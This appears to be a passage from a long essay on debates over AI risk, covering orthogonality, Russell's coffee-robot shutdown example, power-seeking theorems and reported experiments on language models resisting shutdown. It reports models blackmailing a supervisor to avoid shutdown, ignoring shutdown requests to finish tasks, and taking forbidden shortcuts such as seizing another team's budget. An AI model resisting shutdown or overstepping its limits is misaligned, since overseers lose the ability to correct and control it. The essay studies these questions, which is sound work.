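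That left them disagreeing mainly about how hard it is to make a system safe. Pinker wanted engineers to test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuitry. Testing a machine more powerful than humanity would be much harder, since the testers would have to simulate all the ways it might use the world. The Pentium example shows that testing can miss a fault in a narrow, well-understood task, though a calculating error is far less serious than a catastrophe.

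Pinker's debate with Aaronson in June 2022 was mostly about whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea. Pinker argued that because goals must come from outside a system, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so there will be no all-purpose superintelligence, just "better and better gadgets". His conclusion doesn't follow from the separation of goals and intelligence. If the two are separate, the same skill at planning can serve a charity or a drug cartel, which is some reason to expect a general ability that people can apply to many goals.

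Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead he imagined a computer simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster. Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and the simulation would need less than four days. Pinker objected that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so extra speed helps very little. If each added piece of complexity doubles the number of theories to search, searching a thousand times faster allows for only about ten more pieces in the same time. Aaronson replied that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the search. Pinker's stronger objection was that faster thinking does not shorten experiments or clinical trials, so scientists who think a thousand times faster will not make science go a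 thousand times faster.

Pinker's position had shifted by July. In a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker wrote that people could define superintelligence and even recognise it, but that they almost certainly never would, just as they will never meet a real-life Superman. Aaronson called this a big departure, because he had understood Pinker to mean that nobody could even recognise it. If superintelligence is recognisable, whether anyone can build it is a question about engineering and physics. The human brain is poor evidence of a limit because, as Aaronson noted, the width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget had kept it small. Pinker had by then also admitted that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. In the same June essay, he had observed that nobody used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model,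 to answer email or write a legal brief except to show off, though people now use chatbots for both every day.

Neither exchange with Aaronson changed Pinker's view of goals. He still thought it a mistake to expect an intelligent tool to develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and described the standard scenario as a machine with one preposterously generic goal. The dangers he did accept included mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and systems that fool people for nefarious ends.

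In March 2023 Pinker discussed the subject by email with the political commentator Richard Hanania, who had just written about diminishing returns to intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reprints a paragraph in which Pinker complains that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another, so that their ignorance grows exponentially with each one. That is a sound warning about long arguments, but it doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis, which is a single step that Pinker accepts. Hanania wrote that talking to Pinker and to the economist Robin Hanson, another skeptic, had shifted his own views "quite a bit".

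The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, and headed his reply with the line that the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". He had already named several of these dangers to Aaronson four years earlier. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. In November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Four days later, Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced a podcast interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, a question Pinker himself had asked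 in 2015.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Like Pinker, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) suspect that people who fear AI use the word "intelligence" loosely. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* reduces the case for danger to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each, which makes the argument invalid. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal that somebody else has set.

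Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, they see no reason why the machine could not think about its goals and revise them, as people do. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, they accept that the machine could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they have no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten humanity's existence, a program would have to step outside the game and notice, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. An adult who lets a child win at chess also steps outside the game. Müller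 and Cannon ask why a machine that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could certainly think about its final goal, but it could judge other goals only by the one it already holds. Suppose a paperclip machine is considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. It expects to make a billion clips if it keeps its present goal and none if it switches, so by its own standard switching is a terrible idea. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful AI offered the machine 10<sup>17</sup> clips for changing its goal and threatened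 to destroy it otherwise, the machine would accept for the sake of the clips.

Häggström explains why some thoughts seem closed to the machine by distinguishing between being able to consider a statement and believing it. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence helps it reject falsehoods. The Go machine can consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. But if "utility" means games won, the statement is false, and the machine will reject it.

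I think this reply repairs the logic, but it assumes a machine with one clear and settled final goal. Häggström himself says that people lack such a clear view of what they ultimately want, which makes it easier for other people and events to change their goals. A machine that had picked up a jumble of aims in training might be more like a person. Its goals could then drift as it thought about them, and Müller and Cannon would be right that reflection can change an intelligent agent's mind. But their argument doesn't show that the goals would drift towards kindness, unless there are moral truths for the machine to discover.

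### Could a machine discover what is good?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. Some of them expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover these truths much as it would discover mathematical ones, see that paperclips are not worth a single life, and stop making them.

Bostrom had anticipated the objection in 2012. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom did not dispute it. But the man might still be excellent at predicting events and planning for them, and the orthogonality thesis is only about that sort of ability. Even if a fully rational being would have to be moral, a machine could be very powerful without being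 fully rational in that sense.

Häggström takes the possibility more seriously, since it would defeat his own argument about the paperclip machine. He points out that the objection holds only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent machine can learn them, and learning them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 51 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 12.5 percent. Even the higher figure would leave roughly even odds that a machine's intelligence would do nothing to correct a bad goal.

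A machine that obeyed the true morality might not be good for us, either. If that morality required maximising pleasure, the machine might replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom has suggested converting almost all of the accessible universe into such matter and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

Pinker gave Russell a more modest argument for how reasoning can lead to morality, one that does not depend on moral truths existing in the world. He said that once we need to persuade other people, we cannot get away with insisting that only our own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". This may well explain much of human moral progress. But Pinker said the argument holds only if our interests depend on how others treat us, which would not be true of a machine powerful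 enough to ignore people.

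## The 2019 debate over a robot told to fetch coffee

Instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to sensible goals too, though stories about paperclip machines can make the danger seem to depend on silly ones. An essay in The Roots of Progress jokes that anyone who wants to make an apple pie must "first become dictator of the universe". It traces the idea to Steve Omohundro, who proposed in 2008 that AI systems would have certain "basic drives", and to Bostrom, who wrote of instrumental goals in 2012.

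In September 2019, LeCun shared on Facebook the *Scientific American* article in which he and Zador had argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that LeCun had never directly addressed instrumental convergence. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist being shut down, because that would stop it from making money. Russell, Bengio, Zador and the AI researcher Francesca Rossi joined the discussion. Ben Pace later collected their comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

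### Russell's robot and LeCun's replies

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and earn it rewards. The agent is a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best plan for fetching the coffee necessarily includes pressing the button, although the robot has "no desire for power, no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct". He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

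Bengio asked LeCun for his response. LeCun gave five replies, which The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reprinted that October:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and people can turn it off.
2. Only very stupid people would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective, to prevent bad behaviour that they had not foreseen.
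4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus can kill a person without being intelligent at all.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would always win if it had similar computing resources.

Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's claim that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves was "simply and mathematically false." LeCun answered in the thread that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design such machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives. He did not deny in any of his five replies that the robot in Russell's model would press the button. In the first, he accepted that the robot has a reason to preserve itself until the coffee arrives, and in the others he discussed what people would do to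 prevent or survive the consequences.

Zador agreed with most of this but questioned whether switching off the human was the best plan. He argued that a robot that isn't omnipotent would run a considerable risk of retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people, while an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that this was the best plan in the model as he had defined it, and that Zador was in effect denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid. Zador responded that the killer robot's plan was like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is correct but not a natural or likely choice.

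LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, since orangutans and other non-social animals do not try to dominate. This is weak evidence, because dominating others may be of little use to an animal that lives alone, or an orangutan may be unable to plan that far ahead. Neither explanation suggests that a machine good at planning would pass up a means it had identified as useful.

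Rossi asked why anyone would build a machine that could kill people or refuse shutdown without also giving it priorities that put a human life above coffee. She granted that aligning a machine's values with ours was not easy and still a research challenge. Russell answered that people build unaligned machines all the time, because the standard method in AI is to fix an objective in advance and have the machine optimise it.

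Summing up, Bengio said he thought the disagreement was over "whether we can handle the value misalignment problem". It was not clear to him that people could, though it seemed reasonable to think they would be able to in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1 percent chance of it would equal about eight million deaths on average, so someone could share LeCun's optimism and still want a great deal of work on the problem.

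### Working out the robot's choice

Russell gave no figures, but hypothetical ones can illustrate the example. Suppose delivering the coffee earns the robot 1 point, there is a 0.01 chance that the human switches the robot off first, and the effort of disabling the human subtracts 0.001 points. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it disables the human, it is certain to deliver the coffee and scores 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. The robot therefore disables the human, for an expected gain of 0.009 points.

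A safeguard of the kind LeCun had in mind would subtract 10 points for harming the human. Disabling the human would then score −9.001, so the robot would stop doing it. But suppose the robot could also lock the door to keep the human from reaching the switch, losing only 0.002 points. The penalty for harm doesn't cover locking the door, so this would score 0.998, compared with 0.99 for doing neither, and the robot would lock the door.

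| Action | Score with no safeguard | Score with a penalty of 10 for harming the human |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Disable the human | 0.999 | −9.001 |
| Lock the door | 0.998 | 0.998 |

A bigger penalty for harming the human wouldn't stop the robot from locking the door. Anything above 0.009 points was enough to protect the human, and a penalty of a million would still leave the score for locking the door at 0.998. A separate penalty of more than 0.008 for locking doors would work, but the designers would first have to think of it or see the robot lock the door. In his third reply, LeCun expected designers to add terms as problems came up, but here they would have to get through the locked door before they could add one.

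Zador was right that a small risk of retaliation can make violence a bad plan. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that other people retaliate against a robot that disables someone, and stop it before it delivers the coffee. Even without the safeguard, disabling the human then scores 0.98 − 0.001 = 0.979, so the robot leaves the human alone. But locking the door would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of retaliation for doing so was below 0.8 percent. The threat of retaliation therefore steers the robot towards methods that people are less likely to notice or punish, such as Zador's own force field.

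The figures support LeCun's first reply for a single errand. After the coffee arrives, locking the door would lose the robot 0.002 points and gain it nothing. An open-ended task is different. Suppose the robot's objective is to deliver a cup every day for a year, and each day there is a 0.01 chance that someone switches it off for good. If it does nothing to prevent this, it will deliver about 96 cups on average instead of 365. Locking the door on the first day is worth almost 270 points, compared with less than 0.01 for the single errand. How strongly the robot resists therefore depends on how long people want it to work, and many of the most useful tasks have no natural end.

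Russell's "however small" also needs a qualification, because it holds only if pressing the button takes no effort. If the effort subtracts 0.001 points, the robot disables the human only when the chance of being switched off is above 0.1 percent. Making interference difficult, or shutdowns very rare, would remove the incentive without any penalty.

In the thread Russell also recommended a different design, in which the machine is uncertain what people want and leaves alone anything whose value is unclear. Suppose the robot takes a hand on the switch as a sign that the coffee would do harm worth −5 points, perhaps because someone has spilled bleach in it. If the robot locks the door, the coffee has a 0.99 chance of being fine and a 0.01 chance of being harmful, so the expected score is 0.99 − 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.938. Leaving the door open still scores 0.99, so the robot lets the human switch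 it off. Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* about any agent that cares what people want, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting from the street but drops it when told to. The calculation works only if someone has built the robot to subtract points for harm to people.

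Russell's example proves that an agent can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without any desire to survive. If the agent perfectly maximises a fixed objective, it will take any unpenalised step that protects its task, provided the step helps the task more than it hinders it. The example doesn't prove that real systems maximise anything so precisely, that they will notice the steps open to them, or that those steps will be catastrophic for people rather than merely inconvenient, like locking the kitchen door.

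LeCun raised the gap between the model and real machines himself. He wrote that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained each one in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective, so it could not deviate spontaneously. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web partly agreed, and quoted Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's remark that robots still struggled to turn doorknobs. That was a fair description of 2019, but people now give AI agents programming jobs that take many steps, and researchers can observe what the agents do when someone interrupts them.

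### What the skeptics conceded in writing

Zador agreed that value alignment was important and "not a solved problem". He also expected AI to affect society in profound and surprising ways, some of them bad. But he thought talk of killer robots distracted people from more serious issues.

LeCun wrote: "We certainly agree that designing good objectives is hard." Later in the thread he listed four points on which he and Russell perhaps agreed:

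- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objectives must therefore be updatable.
- People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children.

These are substantial concessions. If designers can't predict every consequence of an objective, they can't know in advance that its safeguards are complete, as the locked door example illustrates. LeCun still thought the problem was manageable. He expected machines to be much easier to control than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education influence people only from outside.

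He said the remaining dispute was over the risk of accidentally producing "systems with badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives" that were powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. He thought this risk was low, and that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

The word "somehow" suggests that LeCun could not see why an objective would ever become impossible to modify. Instrumental convergence offers a reason, because a machine would judge a new goal by its present one, as Häggström's paperclip machine does. If the human wanted to reprogram the coffee robot to make tea, it would have as much reason to lock the door as to prevent a shutdown. LeCun could reply that engineers would keep a way in that the robot can't block, and that may well be possible for a coffee robot. He and Russell would still disagree about whether it will be possible for a machine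 that is better than its engineers at finding ways to block them.

LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook's decision, several years earlier, to stop maximising clicks. LeCun cited it as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that it had put this objective into a system connected to billions of people.

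Bengio accepted that people have much more control over machines than over one another, because they can design and train a machine's objective. But he worried that as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems became more powerful and intelligent, they would find it easier to exploit a badly written objective. Each mistake would also do more damage, which might leave little time to react.

### Theorems about seeking power

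Russell's example concerns one robot with one objective. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner, Smith and colleagues first posted in December 2019, examines how common such incentives are across all the objectives an agent might have. Its introduction cites LeCun and Zador's article among those suggesting that such fears come from treating AI systems as if they were human.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power an agent has in a given state, they imagine many different reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every state of the world. For each one they work out the best total reward that the agent could collect from that state onwards, and then they take the average. In symbols:

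POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the best total reward obtainable from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

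Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state gets the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10. In this sense, an agent with more options has more power, and an agent that has been shut down has the fewest options.

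The main theorems compare rearrangements of the same rewards. Suppose an agent can end up in the off state, the kitchen or the garden, and the rewards for these are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The off state has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises only its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown in the other four. With ten places to end up, it would avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with suitable symmetries. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that are unrelated to the game's own score.

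The theorems assume nothing about instincts, so they support Russell against the charge that his argument treats machines as human. But they have large limits, several of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The results apply to optimal agents in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but real systems are rarely optimal and rarely observe everything. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, counted as equally likely, although designers usually try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues also say they do not formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and they only conjecture that such an agent would gather resources at others' expense.

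Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed one of these limits, the requirement that the agent be optimal, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their results cover many ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. The results do not show which setting people will choose.

Thorstad shows how much the result depends on what gets counted. The single off state could be replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep. In the example with ten places to end up, shutdown had the highest reward one time in ten. If 91 Dreamland states replace the off state, there are 100 places in all, and Dreamland contains the best one 91 times in 100. The theorem would then imply that most agents go to Dreamland and stay there, which would solve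 the problem very easily. A sensible agent would presumably see that the 91 states are much the same and value them alike, but in that case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

Counting possibilities is also a poor way to predict what neural networks learn. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, far more give wrong answers on other inputs than give right ones, yet trained networks often give right ones. Turner himself has since criticised using this kind of argument to predict what trained AI systems will do.

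In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the model. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed perfectly in training, and showed that such an agent would often avoid shutdown in new situations. Thorstad objects that this treats the agent as if it learned nothing from training about unfamiliar cases. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. By the same reasoning, a system that has learned to accept shutdown in many settings has probably learned something that applies in new ones, though experiments are needed to determine how much.

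### Do language models resist shutdown?

In 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The report drew attention, but researchers had constructed the situation to put the model under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use.

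Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a simpler test. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on with the problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

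These results look like Russell's robot come to life, but there is a rival explanation. The models had two instructions that conflicted, to finish the problems and to let someone shut them down, and they may not have known which mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, tested this with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a similar set-up:

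| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately went ahead. Even an attempt to hand in the answers early counted as non-compliance, so the 7 percent figure does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. When the shutdown request came only after the models had finished their task, all three complied every time. This fits LeCun's first reply, that the robot has no reason to protect itself once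 it has delivered the coffee.

Google DeepMind concluded that the test provided little evidence of a survival drive. That seems right, but Russell's robot has no survival drive either. It avoids shutdown because a shutdown would interrupt its task, and the transcripts showed Gemini reasoning in much the same way. A reader raised this objection in the comments below the post, suggesting that the model may have seen that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, and complied only because it gave explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that this was a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, tied to a task someone had just set, and that the results gave no evidence that the model had a general tendency to preserve itself. The reader answered that instrumental convergence had only ever meant this sort of reasoning, repeated across many tasks.

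The experiment is consistent with both sides of the debate. One clear sentence stopped the behaviour, which supports LeCun's view that a simple safeguard can work. But someone had to know that the sentence was necessary, and users don't usually think to rank a task against every instruction that might come later.

A better test would change how useful a forbidden action is while keeping everything else the same. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came close to this by giving ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

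How often the models took the shortcut depended strongly on whether it was useful. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that the models could not finish the task honestly, they took it in 37 of 210. In another comparison, where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless cut the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. This fits the coffee calculation reasonably well, because the official procedure still worked in those runs, so the shortcut added little.

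Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also confirmed from the transcripts that the model had tried the official procedure first in 74 of 83 cases. This looks more like an employee bending the rules under pressure than a schemer. Russell's robot, which cares only about finishing, would have attempted the shortcut in all 210 blocked runs, but the models took it in fewer than one in five. In one of those tasks, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. These results illustrate Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will actually do.

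The largest of these tests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), came out in October 2026. It took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to respond. It did this 63,000 times with seven models. It also gave the models a way to check that a request was genuine, because a sudden order to stop might come from an intruder. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one standard set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' work. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three settings.

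Ambiguity again explains much of the resistance. In a smaller run where the models had no way to check requests, Qwen's resistance rate on the second set of tasks rose to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 percent. Some of this resistance was probably prudent. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working, Fable 5 wrongly stopped for 1 of 32 and Qwen for none, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A low rate of resistance is therefore not good in itself, because an outsider can easily sabotage an agent that obeys every order to stop.

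But ambiguity about who sent the request does not explain all the failures. On the recordings of real work, 61 percent of them came after the model had checked the request and confirmed that it was genuine, though these cases made up less than 1 percent of all responses in that setting. Some models wrote explicitly that the task came first. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In all three settings, the models resisted least in response to messages that the team had cancelled the task. This is consistent with resisting in order to finish the task, since cancelling it removes the reason to carry on.

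Thorstad argues that evidence of this kind falls well short of showing that AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Only maths problems were at stake in Schlatter's tests, and a catastrophe would set back many of the goals an agent might have, which would give it a reason to stop. The same objection applies to the 2026 tests, where the worst outcome was a misused budget or an unwanted software fix.

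The tests could also miss more serious resistance. Biyani and colleagues note that they studied only goals that people had given the models for the task, and that a model with a bad goal left over from training might resist more. They also measured only what a model does after a shutdown request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score.

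## The claim that no one would build a dangerous machine

LeCun's main answer to Russell's coffee robot was that nobody would be foolish enough to build it. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Pinker had given much the same advice in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he wrote that the straightforward way to deal with the threat of a "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one."

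Neither man set out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to run like this:

1. Builders can foresee which objectives would make a machine dangerous.
2. Builders have good reasons to avoid those objectives.
3. Builders control which objective the finished machine has.
4. So nobody will build a dangerous machine.

For cars and brakes, all three premises are true. Anyone can foresee that a car will need to stop. A manufacturer that left out the brakes would soon lose its customers, because drivers would be among the first people killed. An inspector can look under the car and see the brakes. How far the comparison supports LeCun's argument depends on whether AI is like a car in each of these ways.

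### Foresight and the feeds that maximised clicks

Russell's counterexample on foresight came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. A social media feed can't show people everything, so a program has to choose what to include. Facebook's program used to favour whatever people were most likely to click on. Clicks are easy to count and seem a reasonable sign of interest.

Suppose 100 people see a plain headline about a council meeting, and four click on it and are glad they did. Another 100 see a headline promising a shocking secret about their town. Twelve click, and ten of those feel cheated. A program that maximises clicks scores the headlines 4 and 12, so it shows everybody the second one. If it subtracted a point for each reader who felt cheated, the scores would be 4 and 2. But the program doesn't count disappointed readers, and its designers may not think of them until clickbait has filled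 the feed.

Russell took this as an answer to LeCun's remark about stupidity, because Facebook had given its platform the wrong objective even though it already reached billions of people for hours every day.

LeCun called the episode unremarkable because Facebook had found the problem and fixed it. The company stopped maximising clicks, and in about 2017 it stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. It limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over those straight from publishers. LeCun expected mistakes with AI as with any new technology, and pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts.

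LeCun's argument is a decent defence of Facebook, but it gives up the first premise, that nobody would build a machine with a harmful objective. He argues only that the engineers corrected the harm once it appeared, not that they foresaw it. His claim is now that nobody would leave a harmful objective uncorrected. This is much easier to believe, but it depends on people noticing the harm while they can still change the objective.

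Russell doubted that people would always notice the harm. Regulators can measure air pollution and tax it, but a social media feed's effects on people's opinions and preferences are much harder to measure. A program that learns by trial and error may learn to change those opinions and preferences because that is the easiest way to get more clicks. Neither he nor LeCun gave figures for the harm, and the feed did nothing to stop engineers from changing its objective, so the example is better evidence that engineers can fail to foresee harm than that AI could cause a catastrophe.

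Russell also asked whether anyone had designed climate change, since LeCun had claimed that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such. He argued that people created corporations to maximise profit, and that fossil fuel companies damaged the climate in pursuit of it. But he added that these companies had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and campaigned to keep burning carbon anyway. If so, they foresaw the harm but had a stronger reason to continue than to stop.

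### Who would have a reason to build one

Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 thread, wrote that people have strong social and economic reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough. They don't have to be stupid or malicious to do this. Suppose a company could earn an extra £2 billion by releasing a system six months early, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that does £500 billion of damage. The expected damage is £5 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth £100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is £1 billion and it does better by releasing early. And if a rival is about to release something equally risky, waiting would cost the company its £2 billion without making the public much safer.

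An accident that killed everyone would also kill the company's managers, just as the car without brakes endangers its own driver. This gives the managers a motive for caution that most polluters lack. But it affects only managers who believe that such an accident could happen. A manager whom LeCun had convinced that the risk was negligible would have no more reason to delay an AI system than any other software.

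Some companies have held back. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from 2026, reports that Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, because of what it was teaching the models. Anthropic also supports a coordinated and verifiable way to pace AI development, which would be less necessary if every company's own interests were enough to make it careful.

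The conclusion that nobody will build a dangerous machine follows only if the premise about motive is true of every builder. If ten developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all ten are careful enough is about 60 percent. With 50 developers, it is about 8 percent. Bengio raised this problem in the thread when he asked how anyone could guarantee that no one would act stupidly, or more likely greedily, and unleash a dangerous AI. He thought this was a reason for concern even without superintelligent machines.

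Some people would build a dangerous system on purpose, and they may not need their own laboratory. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) that if people can keep training a model after its release, nothing stops them from undoing much of its alignment. Respectable developers also deliberately make unsafe models for research. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests.

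LeCun's second machine, built to neutralise the first, would police AI systems but have no authority over people. That might work, but the plan assumes that somebody has already built a dangerous machine. Bengio also worried that the police machines, which would be armed, could themselves be misaligned.

### Goals that come out of training

In the coffee example, the designers write an objective and the robot pursues exactly that. Nobody writes an LLM's goals this way. Developers choose the training examples and the scoring, but they get whatever happened to score well.

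This can go wrong even when the scoring is correct, as it did with the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite another agent, which was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin would have earned identical scores throughout training, so the designers could find out which goal the agent had learned only by moving the coin.

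A failure to collect coins is harmless. With language models, the unintended result can be a good deal nastier.

### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

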